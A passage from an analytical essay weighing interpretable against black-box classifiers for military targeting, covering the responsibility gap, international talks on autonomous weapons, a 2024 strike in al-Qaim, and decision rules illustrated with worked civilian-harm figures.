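The July draft requires explainability more directly than the other texts discussed here, but it doesn't require an interpretable model. A vendor could argue that a network with a post-hoc explanation is explainable, and the draft's supporters would have to show that the explanation isn't good enough. Since 2021, the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. That wording concerns a weapon's effects, which people can sometimes explain without following the whole calculation (the missile hit the lorry because the lorry had the outline of a launcher).

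Two other ICRC proposals might do more to simplify the choice of classifier. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers, which would be excluded as a target. No model can determine from a camera image who will be on the bus when the missile arrives. The remaining tasks would be those for which features such as turrets and tracks are most useful, though a force would still have to distinguish a tank from a tracked excavator.

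In November 2026 the convention's review conference gave government experts two years to develop an instrument. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference used "develop". Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may recommend a binding protocol, but the mandate doesn't commit anyone to one. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, which 163 states had supported in a UN committee the month before.

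As of December 2026, the conference has created no binding duty to make a weapon's software explainable. If the experts keep the word "explainability" in what they draft next, they will have to decide who must receive the explanation and whether it must show what the model actually computed.

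## Is responsibility a reason to accept a less accurate weapon?

Responsibility alone is a poor reason to field a weapon that kills more civilians. A commander who uses a black box can be held responsible for that decision if she knows how often the software goes wrong. An interpretable model can help people find specific faults before they use it and trace the causes of errors afterwards, which may save enough lives to make up for some lost accuracy. But after one American strike in Iraq, the military said it couldn't tell whether software had helped to choose the target, and an interpretable model would not have provided that information.

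### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that when a machine learns its own behaviour and nobody can predict what it will do, it is unfair to blame its makers or operators for the results. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered blaming the programmer, the commander or the machine itself, and found all three unsatisfactory. He thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

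For a classifier that helps to select targets, the argument goes like this:

1. People deserve blame for a death only if they could have foreseen it.
2. When an opaque model mistakes a civilian for a target, nobody could have foreseen that particular mistake.
3. So nobody deserves blame for the death.
4. It is wrong to use a weapon whose mistakes cause deaths that nobody answers for.
5. So it is wrong to let an opaque model select targets.

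Step 3 is only about blame, but step 4 is about answering for a death. If a driver's brakes fail without warning and he hits a child, he may deserve no blame, but people still expect him to stop, say what happened and have the car examined before he drives it again. An army can owe the same things to the family of someone it killed, even when nobody in the army was careless.

The argument also does not show that an army should accept lower accuracy. That conclusion requires a further premise about how many extra deaths are acceptable so that somebody answers for each death. Neither Matthias nor Sparrow was comparing two classifiers, and a person could accept all five steps and conclude that the army should use neither classifier.

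### Answering for an error rate

The usual reply is that a commander can be responsible for a mistake without foreseeing that exact mistake. If a black box wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian vehicles and she sends it over a road with 9,500 of them, she can expect about 190 false flags. She doesn't know which vehicles it will get wrong, but she chooses to use it knowing that it will get some wrong. Similarly, a factory owner who releases a chemical that will make one neighbour in 1,000 ill can't excuse himself by saying that he didn't know which neighbours would fall ill.

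Heller makes a similar argument in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. Heller, a law professor who advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on war crimes, considers the problem of accountability gaps "significantly overstated". He argues that the decision to kill is made by the people who determine what kinds of person and object an autonomous weapon will attack, and that the weapon only carries out their targeting rules. This is convincing when the weapon hits what they meant it to hit, but less convincing when it makes a mistake, because nobody decided that a well-drilling lorry should count as a rocket launcher. For mistakes, the case for holding people responsible has to rest on the error rate that they knew about or should have measured.

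A UN mission that investigated the strike on the school in Minab also examined the decision to attack. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had attacked while aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. It cited the failure to update the intelligence and to confirm that the building was a military target. The finding is against a state, not a named officer, and it isn't a conviction, but the mission was able to assign responsibility for the strike without interpreting a model or settling what part software had played.

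The reply leaves some deaths for which nobody deserves blame. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, imagines autonomous drones that kill several civilians during a month-long operation because the software misreads a traditional clothing pattern. The army had tested the drones on regional clothing, but the error occurs only when a drone sees the pattern from one angle. Kwik calls this a genuine accident, since everyone had taken the precautions they could.

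In his example, though, several platoons have similar incidents. Kwik argues that once a risk becomes knowable, the spirit of IHL requires a force to do what is feasible to prevent the harm from recurring, but he doesn't claim that every part of his proposal is binding law. A commander who hears about the first death and launches the same drones over the same village the next morning can't blame the opacity of the model. She needs to know that the pattern causes the software to make mistakes, but not why. Whether she hears about the mistakes depends on how well the platoons report them, and a platoon can report a black box's mistakes as easily as an interpretable model's.

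A careful commander with an interpretable model can also have a genuine accident, for example because the radar reports the wrong height. So choosing an interpretable model can at most narrow the gap in blame.

### What a readable model adds

A readable model lets someone know about a specific flaw in advance, not just an error rate. Suppose a reviewer sees that line 3 of the invented rule list for radar tracks mislabels rescue helicopters, but approves the list anyway. If a crew then shoots one down, she can hardly call a resulting death unforeseeable. This gives a negligent official a motive not to read the list. An army can remove that motive by making a named person responsible for reading it, so that failing to read it is itself a fault.

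It would be better if the reviewer sent the list back and nobody shot down the helicopter. An army comparing the two models should count this as a safety benefit but shouldn't count it again under accountability.

A readable model also provides evidence after a failure. If engineers have the helicopter's recorded speed and height, they can follow the track down the list to line 3. Investigators can then ask whether the training data included any helicopters, whether the reviewer noticed the problem, and whether anyone told the commander about the hospital's flight route. A different person may be responsible for each. With a black box, investigators could blame the model in general terms without investigating any of them.

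Engineers can still test a black box by feeding the recorded track back into it with small changes. They may find that the output switches from "military" to "civilian" at around 100 metres. With four or five inputs, they might learn nearly as much this way as they would from reading the list. They would learn less with a camera image, but the interpretable designs for images also have an opaque first stage. Readability therefore gives the clearest evidence on structured data, where the accuracy gap is probably close to zero and an army seldom has to give up accuracy to get a readable model.

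### Medicine uses treatments that nobody can explain

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, defends accurate black boxes against critics who think a doctor neglects a moral duty by following one without a rationale for the individual patient. He replies that doctors already make many decisions whose basis nobody fully understands. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. When knowledge of causes is incomplete, he argues, showing that a method produces good results can matter more than explaining how it works.

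In an earlier essay, *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London writes that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at such tasks and undervalue statistical methods that often outperform them. If a doctor rejects the better method because she prefers reasoning she can follow, her patients get worse care. An army would be doing the same if it rejected the classifier that harms fewer civilians because its lawyers preferred one they could read.

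The comparison with medicine is limited because London's defence assumes that someone has checked the results. In a drug trial, researchers give some patients the treatment and others a placebo or an older drug, then record what happens to both groups. Armies can test a classifier on a range, but they can't run such a trial with strikes, and they often never find out what was in a vehicle they destroyed. Enemies can also disguise their vehicles to fool the classifier, a problem that doesn't arise when testing aspirin. An army that has tested its black box only in easy conditions can't use London's argument, because it doesn't know whether the black box is more accurate where it will be fighting.

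But the lack of trials affects the interpretable model too. It gives an army reason to distrust small differences in test scores, whichever model scores higher, and to value any extra way of checking a model. It doesn't show that an army should accept a less accurate model when it has good reason to think the difference in accuracy is real.

Consent is the other obvious difference. A patient usually agrees to a treatment, takes the risk for her own benefit and can ask another doctor. A lorry driver under a drone has agreed to nothing and gains nothing from the strike. This is a reason to demand much more of a weapon than of a drug. But it doesn't settle which classifier to use, because the driver has agreed neither to die from a mistake that nobody can explain nor to face a higher chance of dying so that somebody can explain it.

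In some hospitals, a slightly less accurate diagnostic tool may do more good if doctors understand it, because a diagnosis helps a patient only if her doctor uses it well. But an army has little reason to rely on this benefit, since people in the experiments read models and still followed the models' mistakes.

### Soldiers can't fully explain themselves either

In *I, Black Box*, Kovite (2019) doubts that a human soldier could say why he fired, which people who object to opaque weapons often assume. Kovite, an American Red Cross lawyer and reserve officer in the US Army's legal corps, draws on experiments about how well people know their own reasons. In one, students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. They said they liked the box or that their mothers used it, and none mentioned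 the words. In another, people chose the more attractive of two photographed women, and the experimenter then sometimes showed them the rejected photograph as if they had chosen it. They noticed only a quarter of the time, and otherwise gave reasons for choosing the woman they had rejected.

If Kovite is right, a soldier's sincere account of a killing can be wrong about the cause, much as a post-hoc explanation of a network can be. She describes American soldiers in Afghanistan in 2011 who called in an air attack on people they took for men building a fighting position, at least one of them armed. The people were girls cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. The soldiers had been attacked in that area every day for a week, and Kovite suspects that this shaped what they saw. She adds that a well-designed algorithm would probably have avoided the error. That is speculation,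 because a network trained on few pictures of girls carrying sickles might have made the same error.

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. Nobody asks what a judge's neurons were doing when she explains a sentence, they reasoned, so it seems unfair to reject an algorithm because people can't follow its every step. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh disagreed in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), arguing that people should in some situations demand more transparency from algorithms than from other people.

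There are at least three reasons to require transparency of a weapon's classifier but not of a soldier. An army can copy one classifier, flaws included, into thousands of drones, whereas a soldier's prejudice stays with him unless he passes it on. People also have long experience of how other people go wrong (they tire, panic and want revenge), so an officer can plan for that. She has no such experience of a network that mistakes a clothing pattern for a weapon when viewed from one side. The third reason, which seems the strongest, is that engineers can choose what form a classifier takes but nobody can choose the form of a soldier's brain, so it is consistent to require transparency only of the classifier.

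Kovite concludes that weapons whose software could produce explanations for its decisions might be easier to correct than soldiers are. This is an argument for explainable AI, and she doesn't use the opacity of human decisions to excuse black boxes. The comparison with soldiers shows at most that opacity alone doesn't make a weapon impermissible. It doesn't help an army that has already decided to use software choose between two classifiers.

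A more useful example of hers is the 2015 American attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed about 40 civilians. One of the aircrew had asked whether the people outside might be civilians. The man on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile. Nobody can say what he was thinking, but people can quote his reply and see what was wrong with it, presumably because a record of the conversation survived.

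### A death in al-Qaim

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three people at a US base in Jordan. In al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, a missile hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that machine-learning algorithms had helped narrow down the targets, as The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen* (2024) reported.

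The US military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi by mistake. One source had listed him among a militia's dead, but most, including people who spoke directly to Airwars, said he belonged to no armed group. Two years after the strike, reporters asked whether AI had caused the error. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a military spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. If the second answer is true, the first is very weak evidence that AI was not used, because an investigator with no record of when the software ran would find no indication of it either way.

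In The Independent's account of the joint investigation, *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), the law professor Jessica Dorsey infers that the military is not keeping records of its targeting assessments. Her inference is reasonable, but a spokesperson's answer doesn't prove it, because somebody else may hold the records in a classified system, or nobody may have looked. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm, and says the military has not so far used them to examine the technology behind the choice of target.

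Nobody has shown that a classifier made a mistake in al-Qaim, either. The car may have been the intended target, with al-Rawi as a bystander whom nobody saw. The military says that it found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of collateral damage. An investigator trying to establish what happened would need to find out:

1. whether software flagged the car
2. what label and confidence score it displayed
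3. what the analysts and the commander did with that output
4. why the model produced it

Good records would be enough to answer the first three questions for any kind of model. Only the fourth depends on whether people can read the model, and even then engineers need the original image and the exact software version. Al-Rawi's family would have learned nothing from a three-line rule list if nobody had recorded that it was used. But with full records, engineers could rerun even a black box on the saved image, blank out parts of the image and see when the label changed.

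Keeping such records doesn't make a model less accurate. The agency that now runs Project Maven has already created a standard disclosure for intelligence products that AI generates, according to Airwars. If analysts kept that disclosure in the target's file until after the strike, an investigator could at least answer the first question. An army that accepted a less accurate model for the sake of accountability, but kept no records, would kill more civilians and still be unable to use the evidence the model provided.

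Secrecy is a separate obstacle. Shabibi reports that Maven's part in the 2019 attack on a vehicle in Syria became public only in 2026, and that the Pentagon never released the results of its second review. Somebody evidently knew that the software had detected the vehicle, but the survivor didn't because the military hadn't published that information.

### What could an army tell the families?

Suppose an army fields the close interpretable model from the example of 10,000 vehicles, which flags 285 civilian vehicles compared with the black box's 190. A woman is killed in a vehicle that the black box would not have flagged. Could the army tell her family that it accepted a less accurate model so that someone could be held responsible for deaths like hers?

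Someone who judges weapons by expected harm would say that accountability counts only if it prevents other deaths. It might do so by helping engineers to repair the model. Say that the black box leads the army to strike *a* civilian vehicles a month. The interpretable model leads it to strike *b* a month until engineers repair it after *k* months, and *c* a month from then on. If *c* is less than *a* and *a* is less than *b*, the two models have done equal harm after

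T = k × (b − c) / (a − c)

months. With a = 10, b = 15, c = 8 and k = 2, that is seven months, and in a longer war the interpretable model does less harm. If engineers can also retrain the black box after four months and bring it down to 9, the break-even point moves to ten months. If the army never learns which strikes were mistakes, nobody repairs anything, and the interpretable model goes on killing more people for as long as the war lasts.

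On this view, the army can give the woman's family an honest answer only if it expected the repairs to save more people than the extra mistakes would kill. The family may reasonably reply that the army should not have treated her as a means of debugging software.

The alternative to adding up deaths is to ask what the army could say to each person it puts at risk. Heller quotes a well-known version of this kind of view from Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings. Heyns held that a human being should decide afresh each time whether to use force, and that a machine can't do justice to the decision "even if it may be more accurate than humans". Neither a five-line rule list nor a neural network deliberates about anyone's life, so if Heyns is right, there is reason to reject both as autonomous weapons rather than to prefer the less accurate one.

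A readable model shows how it reached its output, but that also doesn't justify a strike by itself. London cites the computer scientist William Swartout, for whom justifying a system's action means saying why it is reasonable by the principles of the field. The family could learn from a readable model that the software added eight points for tubes on a raised bed. To justify the strike, the army would have to say why such tubes were good enough grounds for killing someone, and what anyone did to check. Officers would have to explain this whichever model they used.

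Before the strike, nobody knows who will die. If the risk is the same for everyone, each civilian driver has a 2 per cent chance of being flagged by the black box and a 3 per cent chance of being flagged by the interpretable model. Each driver therefore has reason to prefer the black box, so an army that had to justify its choice to each driver would choose the same model as one that wanted to minimise expected deaths.

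The two approaches can lead to different choices when the risk is spread unevenly. Suppose 100 of the 9,500 civilian vehicles are well-drilling lorries, and the black box flags 90 of these and 100 of the other 9,400 vehicles, while the interpretable model flags 3 per cent of every type. The black box then gives a well driller a 90 per cent chance of being falsely flagged and every other driver a chance of about 1 per cent. It still flags 95 fewer civilian vehicles in total than the interpretable model. But the well drillers have a much stronger complaint against the black box than any other driver has against the interpretable model, so someone who gives priority to the strongest individual complaint would choose the interpretable model.

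An army that knew all this wouldn't have to choose between them. It could protect the drillers and everyone else by keeping the black box and forbidding strikes on anything that might be a drilling lorry until someone had taken a second look. The hard part is finding the pattern before the drillers die. Reading the model helps the army find it when the inputs are structured, and for camera images the army can test each type of civilian vehicle separately.

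So if accountability means only that the army can say who was at fault, the answer to the woman's family is no. The army could defend the less accurate model only by showing that it expected the model to reduce the danger to civilians over time, or to spare some civilians a far greater danger than the others face. Even with evidence, that defence may not satisfy the family.

Families sometimes ask for something more basic. Al-Rawi's brother Anmar told reporters that there had to be "some sort of recognition and apology". According to The Independent, the family received a two-line letter of condolence that didn't say how al-Rawi had died. Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty provision on weapon reviews, points out that some civilian rules on automated data processing already require an explanation as part of the response to people it harms. It proposes a similar legal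 requirement for autonomous weapons. An army could meet much of this requirement by keeping records, investigating properly and telling families what it found.

The survivors can get advice more easily from a readable model than from records. A well driller who learns that the software reacts to a raised mast can lower his before he sets off. The army might hesitate to tell him, because a rocket crew could use the same advice.

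## Which model should be chosen when the gap is small, and which when it is large?

When the accuracy gap is close to zero, an army should choose the interpretable model. When the gap is small but real, it should choose that model only if its own trials show that better review, or better performance in unfamiliar conditions, makes up for the extra mistakes. When the gap is large, an interpretable model that wrongly flags far more civilians is a bad choice. The black box may be a bad choice too, because the army can also leave the task to people or give the software an easier one.

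These answers come from applying four decision rules to the same cases. Let B be the best black box and I the best interpretable model. For any model m, P(m) is its performance, X(m) is how well people can explain it, and H(m) is the civilian harm the army expects from using it.

- Parity rule: choose I if P(I) ≥ P(B). Otherwise the army may field B. This is the ban that Rudin proposed, applied to weapons.
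- Minimums rule: among the models with P(m) ≥ P_min and X(m) ≥ X_min, choose the one with the highest P(m). This is the legal guideline from *Performance or Explainability?*.
- Least-harm rule: choose the option with the lowest H(m), after allowing for the mistakes that reviewers will catch and the conditions in which the army will fight.
- Explanation rule: never field a model unless X(m) ≥ X*, a fixed standard, however well the model performs.

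If X_min is high enough to exclude every black box, the minimums rule is nearly the same as the explanation rule, except that it also rules out models that perform badly. Wood notes that numerous bodies have argued against unexplainable AI in weapons, but his two examples, the Red Cross and the Pentagon, list explainability only as a relevant factor, which is much weaker than the explanation rule.

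### Which methods can people explain?

Applying the explanation rule requires telling explainable methods from the rest. In *The comparative ethics of artificial-intelligence methods for military applications*, Rowe (2022) of the US Naval Postgraduate School sorts AI methods into nine groups and asks how easily someone could justify using each to apply lethal force. He favours software that reaches a conclusion in a few logical steps, because it can print those steps and a user can ask "why" about any of them. His example is a system that labels a vehicle hostile because it has an adversary's markings and is in an area the adversary controls.

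Neural networks do badly in this comparison. Measuring the influence of each input often doesn't help to explain them, because combinations of inputs matter more than single ones. Rowe also criticizes some methods that people can read. Long chains of if-then rules are hard to follow, and a decision tree depends on thresholds that may be hard to defend. For example, the invented rule list for radar tracks clearly shows that it treats 100 metres as low, but its designer would still have to justify choosing 100 rather than 120.

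Rowe concludes that transparency is the most important way to make military AI more ethical. His article is a short perspective piece with no experiments, and he doesn't say how many extra mistakes an army should accept for the sake of transparency. The article therefore supports preferring simple methods when other things are equal, but it doesn't support the explanation rule.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) comes close to rejecting that rule. It accepts that it may be impossible to explain a machine-learning system's individual decisions in human terms, and adds, "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." It argues that testing can still establish the overall level of risk. That is true only if the tests resemble wartime conditions, because a system that scores well in familiar scenes can still fail in new ones, as in Shaya's radar experiment.

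### Radar tracks with almost no gap

In the first case, software sorts radar tracks by speed, height and a few other measured features. Suppose engineers test both models on 1,000 tracks. The models disagree on 40, and each is right on 20 of those, so the measured gap is zero.

The true gap could still be about a percentage point. To be 95 per cent confident that the black box is less than half a point better, engineers would need about 4,300 tracks, assuming that the models still disagreed on 4 per cent of them and each was right on half of those. The parity rule and the minimums rule therefore both need a stated margin within which two scores count as equal. Without one, either rule would choose the black box for a lead of a tenth of a point, which might be luck.

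When the gap is small, the parity rule with a margin selects the interpretable model. The minimums rule allows either model if both meet its minimums, and the army can then choose the one that people can explain better. The least-harm rule also favours the interpretable model, since a reviewer may find and remove a bad line. The explanation rule favours it too.

### Vehicles in a town, with a large gap

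In another example, the software has to recognise vehicles in cluttered urban imagery. With the invented figures given earlier, the black box wrongly flags 190 of 9,500 civilian vehicles, and the much less accurate interpretable model flags 950.

The parity rule permits the black box. The minimums rule also permits it if it meets both minimums. A model that flags one civilian vehicle in ten would presumably fail any sensible P_min for a town. Under the least-harm rule, the black box is also better than the interpretable model, though using neither may be better still.

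The explanation rule allows different models depending on what counts as an explanation. If people must be able to follow the whole calculation, the rule excludes both models, because even interpretable image models use an opaque network to find features. If people only need to follow the steps after the features are found, the army may field the interpretable model, which wrongly flags 760 more civilian vehicles than the black box. If a heat map is enough, the black box is allowed too. The rule is defensible here only in its strictest form, which effectively bans image classifiers for this task.

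### Missile defence without time for review

A ship under missile attack has seconds to respond, and usually few civilians are in the air nearby. Often designers don't have to choose between interpretability and accuracy, because defences such as the Phalanx already work from a few readable rules.

Suppose, though, that the enemy has missiles with good decoys, and that a learned black box identifies 99 per cent of the real missiles while the best readable rules identify 96 per cent. Against 20 missiles, the chance that the software overlooks at least one is 18 per cent with the black box and 56 per cent with the readable rules. (This assumes that the misses are independent, which may be wrong for 20 missiles of the same type.)

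The parity rule permits the black box, and so does the minimums rule if X_min is low enough for a task with few civilians. Under the explanation rule, the ship would keep the readable rules and be much more likely to be hit, although nobody on board could read an explanation in time to act on it. Defenders of the explanation rule would have to argue that checking the model beforehand or investigating it afterwards is worth that risk.

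Applied literally to a battery defending a ship, the least-harm rule would oddly ignore the crew, because sailors aren't civilians. It would compare the models only on how often they would fire at a passing airliner. A military would have to count its own people as well, or use the rule only to choose between models that protect them about equally. This problem doesn't arise if the battery defends a city, because every missile that gets through may kill civilians.

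Civilians may still be at risk where few are present, as the USS Vincennes case shows. Wood mentions that many missile-defence systems can also fire on fast crewed aircraft without a human decision. He makes a similar case for opaque AI in air combat. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, software pilots reliably outperformed human pilots in several respects, and he considers targeting mistakes much less likely in combat between fighter jets than elsewhere. His argument is sound as long as the software engages targets only in airspace closed to civilian flights.

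### Where the rules agree

| Rule | Radar tracks, gap near zero | Urban vehicles, large gap | Missile defence, black box better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Interpretable model | Black box allowed | Black box allowed |
| Minimums | Either, if scores within the margin count as equal | Black box if it meets both minimums, otherwise neither | Black box if it meets both minimums |
| Least harm | Interpretable model if reading it exposes faults | Black box or neither | Black box if missed missiles endanger civilians, otherwise the model less likely to hit an airliner |
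| Explanation | Interpretable model | Neither, on a strict reading | Readable rules |

All four rules allow the interpretable model for radar tracks. On the other two tasks, the explanation rule gives a different answer from the other three, and only it can require an army to use a model that the army knows will do more harm. The parity rule is too permissive because it compares the models only with each other. It would allow a black box that wrongly flagged a third of the civilian vehicles in a town if the interpretable model did worse.

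The minimums rule and the least-harm rule are better because each can reject both models. The two rules usually select the same model if the army defines "performance" as low expected harm in the conditions where it will fight. The remaining disagreement is over whether explainability needs its own minimum to support investigations.

### When the gap is small but real

Suppose the interpretable model is the close one, which wrongly flags 285 civilian vehicles compared with the black box's 190. Let F be the number of civilian vehicles a model flags if all conditions are familiar, G the number if all are unfamiliar, s the share of vehicles that the software meets in unfamiliar conditions, and r the share of false positives that reviewers catch. The interpretable model leaves fewer civilian vehicles exposed to attack if

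(1 − r_I) × [(1 − s)F_I + sG_I] < (1 − r_B) × [(1 − s)F_B + sG_B]

In the earlier example, the two models broke even if the catch rate in review was about 47 per cent instead of 20. Without review, they broke even if a third of the vehicles were in conditions where only the black box got worse. Only the second of these can help an autonomous weapon, because it acts without review.

An army rarely knows these figures in advance. Suppose it thinks its reviewers will either catch 60 per cent of the interpretable model's false positives, leaving 114 civilian vehicles misidentified, or catch only the same share as they would with the black box, leaving 228. With the black box, 152 would remain. The army should then choose the interpretable model only if it thinks the better outcome is more than two-thirds likely. The published experiments on reading models don't justify that much confidence, so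 the army would need a trial with its own operators, which is cheap compared with buying the wrong system.

With this small gap, the army would choose the interpretable model under the explanation rule, whatever the trial's result. Under the parity rule it could use the black box, and under the minimums rule it would choose the black box if that model met both minimums. Both rules rely on ordinary test scores, which don't include the effects of review or shift, so they can lead the army to use the black box even when the interpretable model would do less harm in use. Only the least-harm rule depends directly on the trial. Without evidence that review or shift favours the interpretable model, the army should assume that the measured gap will persist and use the black box, if it uses either.

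### Leaving the task to people

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive requires a judgment about whether using AI instead of existing technology is worth the risks. For AI components with a major risk or worse, it adds that staff should record the reasons and have them agreed at the appropriate level. An army that follows the directive must consider whether to automate at all before it compares two classifiers.

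Suppose analysts without software can inspect only 2,000 of the example's 10,000 vehicles, chosen at random. About 100 of these are military, and the analysts find 90. They also wrongly flag 57 of the 1,900 civilian vehicles, or 3 per cent. The black box wrongly flags only 2 per cent of civilian vehicles, but this amounts to 190 because it processes all 10,000 vehicles. It also finds 480 military vehicles. The analysts wrongly flag 0.63 civilian vehicles for each military vehicle they find, compared with 0.40 for the black box.

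So the black box is better if the army needs to find most of the military vehicles, perhaps because those vehicles are shelling a town. If the army needs to find only a few, the analysts are better because they put fewer civilians at risk. The UK Ministry of Defence suggests that a new system may have to perform at least as well overall as the one it replaces. In this example, the black box would meet that standard if performance were measured by error rate, but not if it were measured by the number of civilian vehicles flagged.

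People make mistakes too when the task is left to them. Rowe warns that they tend to predict what they have seen before, which is dangerous when an enemy is trying to deceive them, and that they may have unethical intentions. People can't do the task at all when missiles arrive within seconds.

### Giving the software an easier task

An army can instead limit where, when or against what it uses the software. The British directive requires measures that constrain a system's behaviour and mentions limits of place, time and function. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* similarly argues that unreliability affects how, when and where a force may use such weapons, but supports no blanket conclusion about them.

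The law already allows for this. Kwik and colleagues write that the inaccurate Scud missile, which Iraq fired at Israeli cities in the Gulf War, might pass a legal review if its designers had meant it only for places without civilians. By the same reasoning, they argue, a classifier with very low specificity isn't necessarily indiscriminate if it is used underwater. They add that a system need not be tested for civilian harm if it operates only among military objects.

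Suppose the army uses its software only on open ground, where it meets 200 civilian vehicles, instead of in the town, where it meets 9,500. The much less accurate interpretable model, which wrongly flags one in ten, would then flag 20. That is far fewer than the 190 the black box flags in the town, but the black box would flag only four on open ground if its error rate stayed the same. The black box would therefore still be more accurate, but choosing the interpretable model would mean wrongly flagging 16 extra civilian vehicles instead of 760. Better review could more easily make up for this smaller difference.

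A narrower task can also suit readable features better. A ministry could require the model to identify only tanks in the open, with the turret and tracks in view, rather than classify every vehicle.

The enemy can defeat this approach by staying in the town. Civilians may move onto the open ground, especially if they are fleeing the fighting. Commanders whose system works well in the desert will want to use it in the suburbs. The limit protects people only if someone keeps checking that it still fits the place, and the software may need a reliable position fix to stay within the limit when the enemy is jamming.

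### Readable rules that can veto

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, set out in more detail the hybrid that Kwik and colleagues had outlined, which would let an army keep its black box. The part that may contain opaque learned models lists the possible attacks, each a combination of target, weapon and method of delivery, and removes those aimed directly at people or objects that the law protects. It then predicts the results of the remaining attacks and scores each result for military advantage and for civilian welfare. The expected score of attack d in situation s is

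ev(d) = Σ p(r | s, d) × v(r)

where p is the probability of result r and v is the score of that result.

The other part consists of explicit rules that people can read. They check five things:

1. whether another target offers the same military advantage with less danger to civilians
2. whether the attack is proportionate
3. whether it has the best available balance of advantage and civilian harm
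4. whether it achieves enough of what the commander wants
5. whether a treaty forbids the weapon

The system rejects any attack that fails even one test, and if every attack fails, it doesn't attack. Zurek and colleagues defend opaque scoring by comparing it with human judgment. Any commander would rather cause five civilian deaths than ten, but few could say exactly how much weight they gave a museum versus a hotel.

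An advantage of the explicit part is that a lawyer can find kinds of mistakes in a written rule that they couldn't find in a neural network. The paper's own proportionality test provides an example. As printed, it passes an attack if the expected military advantage is at most p times the civilian score, where p is a constant and a higher civilian score means less harm. If p is 2 and the civilian score is 5, an attack with an advantage of 8 passes, but one with an advantage of 12 fails, even though it does the same harm and the law would be more likely to permit it. The comparison seems to be the wrong way round. The earlier paper by Kwik and colleagues has it in the expected form, in which harm divided by advantage must be at most p.

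But the veto cannot correct a wrong label. In the earlier case of a bus mistaken for an armoured vehicle, the software might predict no civilian deaths. Harm divided by advantage would then be zero, so the attack would pass the proportionality test whatever the value of p. Zurek and colleagues take the step that separates lawful from unlawful targets as "granted", although they acknowledge that it requires sophisticated recognition. They expect it to be easier for aircraft than for people who may be taking part in the fighting. The army would still have to choose a classifier for that step, with the same accuracy gap.

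A veto does more good when its rules use information that doesn't come from the classifier. For example, a laser could measure each vehicle that the black box labels "tank", and a rule could reject anything longer than 12 metres. Suppose such rules reject 40 per cent of the black box's 190 false positives and 3 per cent of its 480 correct flags. That leaves 114 civilian vehicles and about 466 military ones still flagged. These rules are also fast enough for missile defence, where one might reject any object that has followed a published air route at the speed of an airliner. But an enemy who learns such a rule can imitate whatever triggers it.

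Rowe suggests a related design, in which a separate neural network estimates how many civilians an attack would harm and if-then rules act on the estimate. He warns that someone would then have to defend the threshold, for instance by arguing that a 0.6 probability of killing a civilian is acceptable. The rules would make the threshold visible, but the estimate would still come from a black box.

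### Running two models side by side

An army could use a reviewer's time much better than by having them check every flag if it fielded the black box, ran the interpretable model alongside it, and had the reviewer examine only the cases where the two disagree. Suppose the close interpretable model agrees with 460 of the black box's 480 correct flags and 120 of its 190 false positives. The reviewer then has 90 disputed flags to examine instead of 670, and 70 of the 90 are civilian vehicles.

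The 120 shared mistakes would go through without review. There could easily be that many, since engineers would probably train both models on the same pictures, and both may misclassify a raised drilling mast as a launcher. Agreement between the models could also make commanders too confident. Under the British directive, staff should identify alternative sources of information where AI advises an operator, but a second model that uses the same camera hardly counts as one.

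Using both models works less well as the gap widens. If reviewers also had to examine vehicles that only the interpretable model flagged, the model with the large accuracy gap would send them at least 760 civilian vehicles. In missile defence, nobody has time to settle a disagreement between the models, so the designers would have to decide beforehand which one to follow. Engineers would also have to maintain and troubleshoot two models, which is also Rudin's complaint about explained black boxes.

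### Making suppliers report the best readable result

A buyer can make these choices only if someone has built a good interpretable model. Rudin's reporting duty gives suppliers a reason to try to build one. She also suggests that selling a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists could count as false advertising. A buyer could pay a lump sum for an interpretable model to replace the income the supplier would have earned from a secret one. Rudin would release such models to the public, which an army presumably wouldn't do with a targeting model, but the payment would work just as well under a secret contract.

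The duty's weakness is that a supplier who wants to sell the black box has little reason to build the interpretable model well. If the interpretable model scores low, the task may need a complex model, or the supplier may only have used a poor search method. Rudin notes that the two are hard to tell apart when the method doesn't find the best solution. For rule lists, a ministry can also ask for proof that the list is the best one for the training data. The CORELS algorithm, which produced the three-rule model for predicting arrests, found its list in under a minute and proved that no other list did better on the training data when judged on both errors and length.

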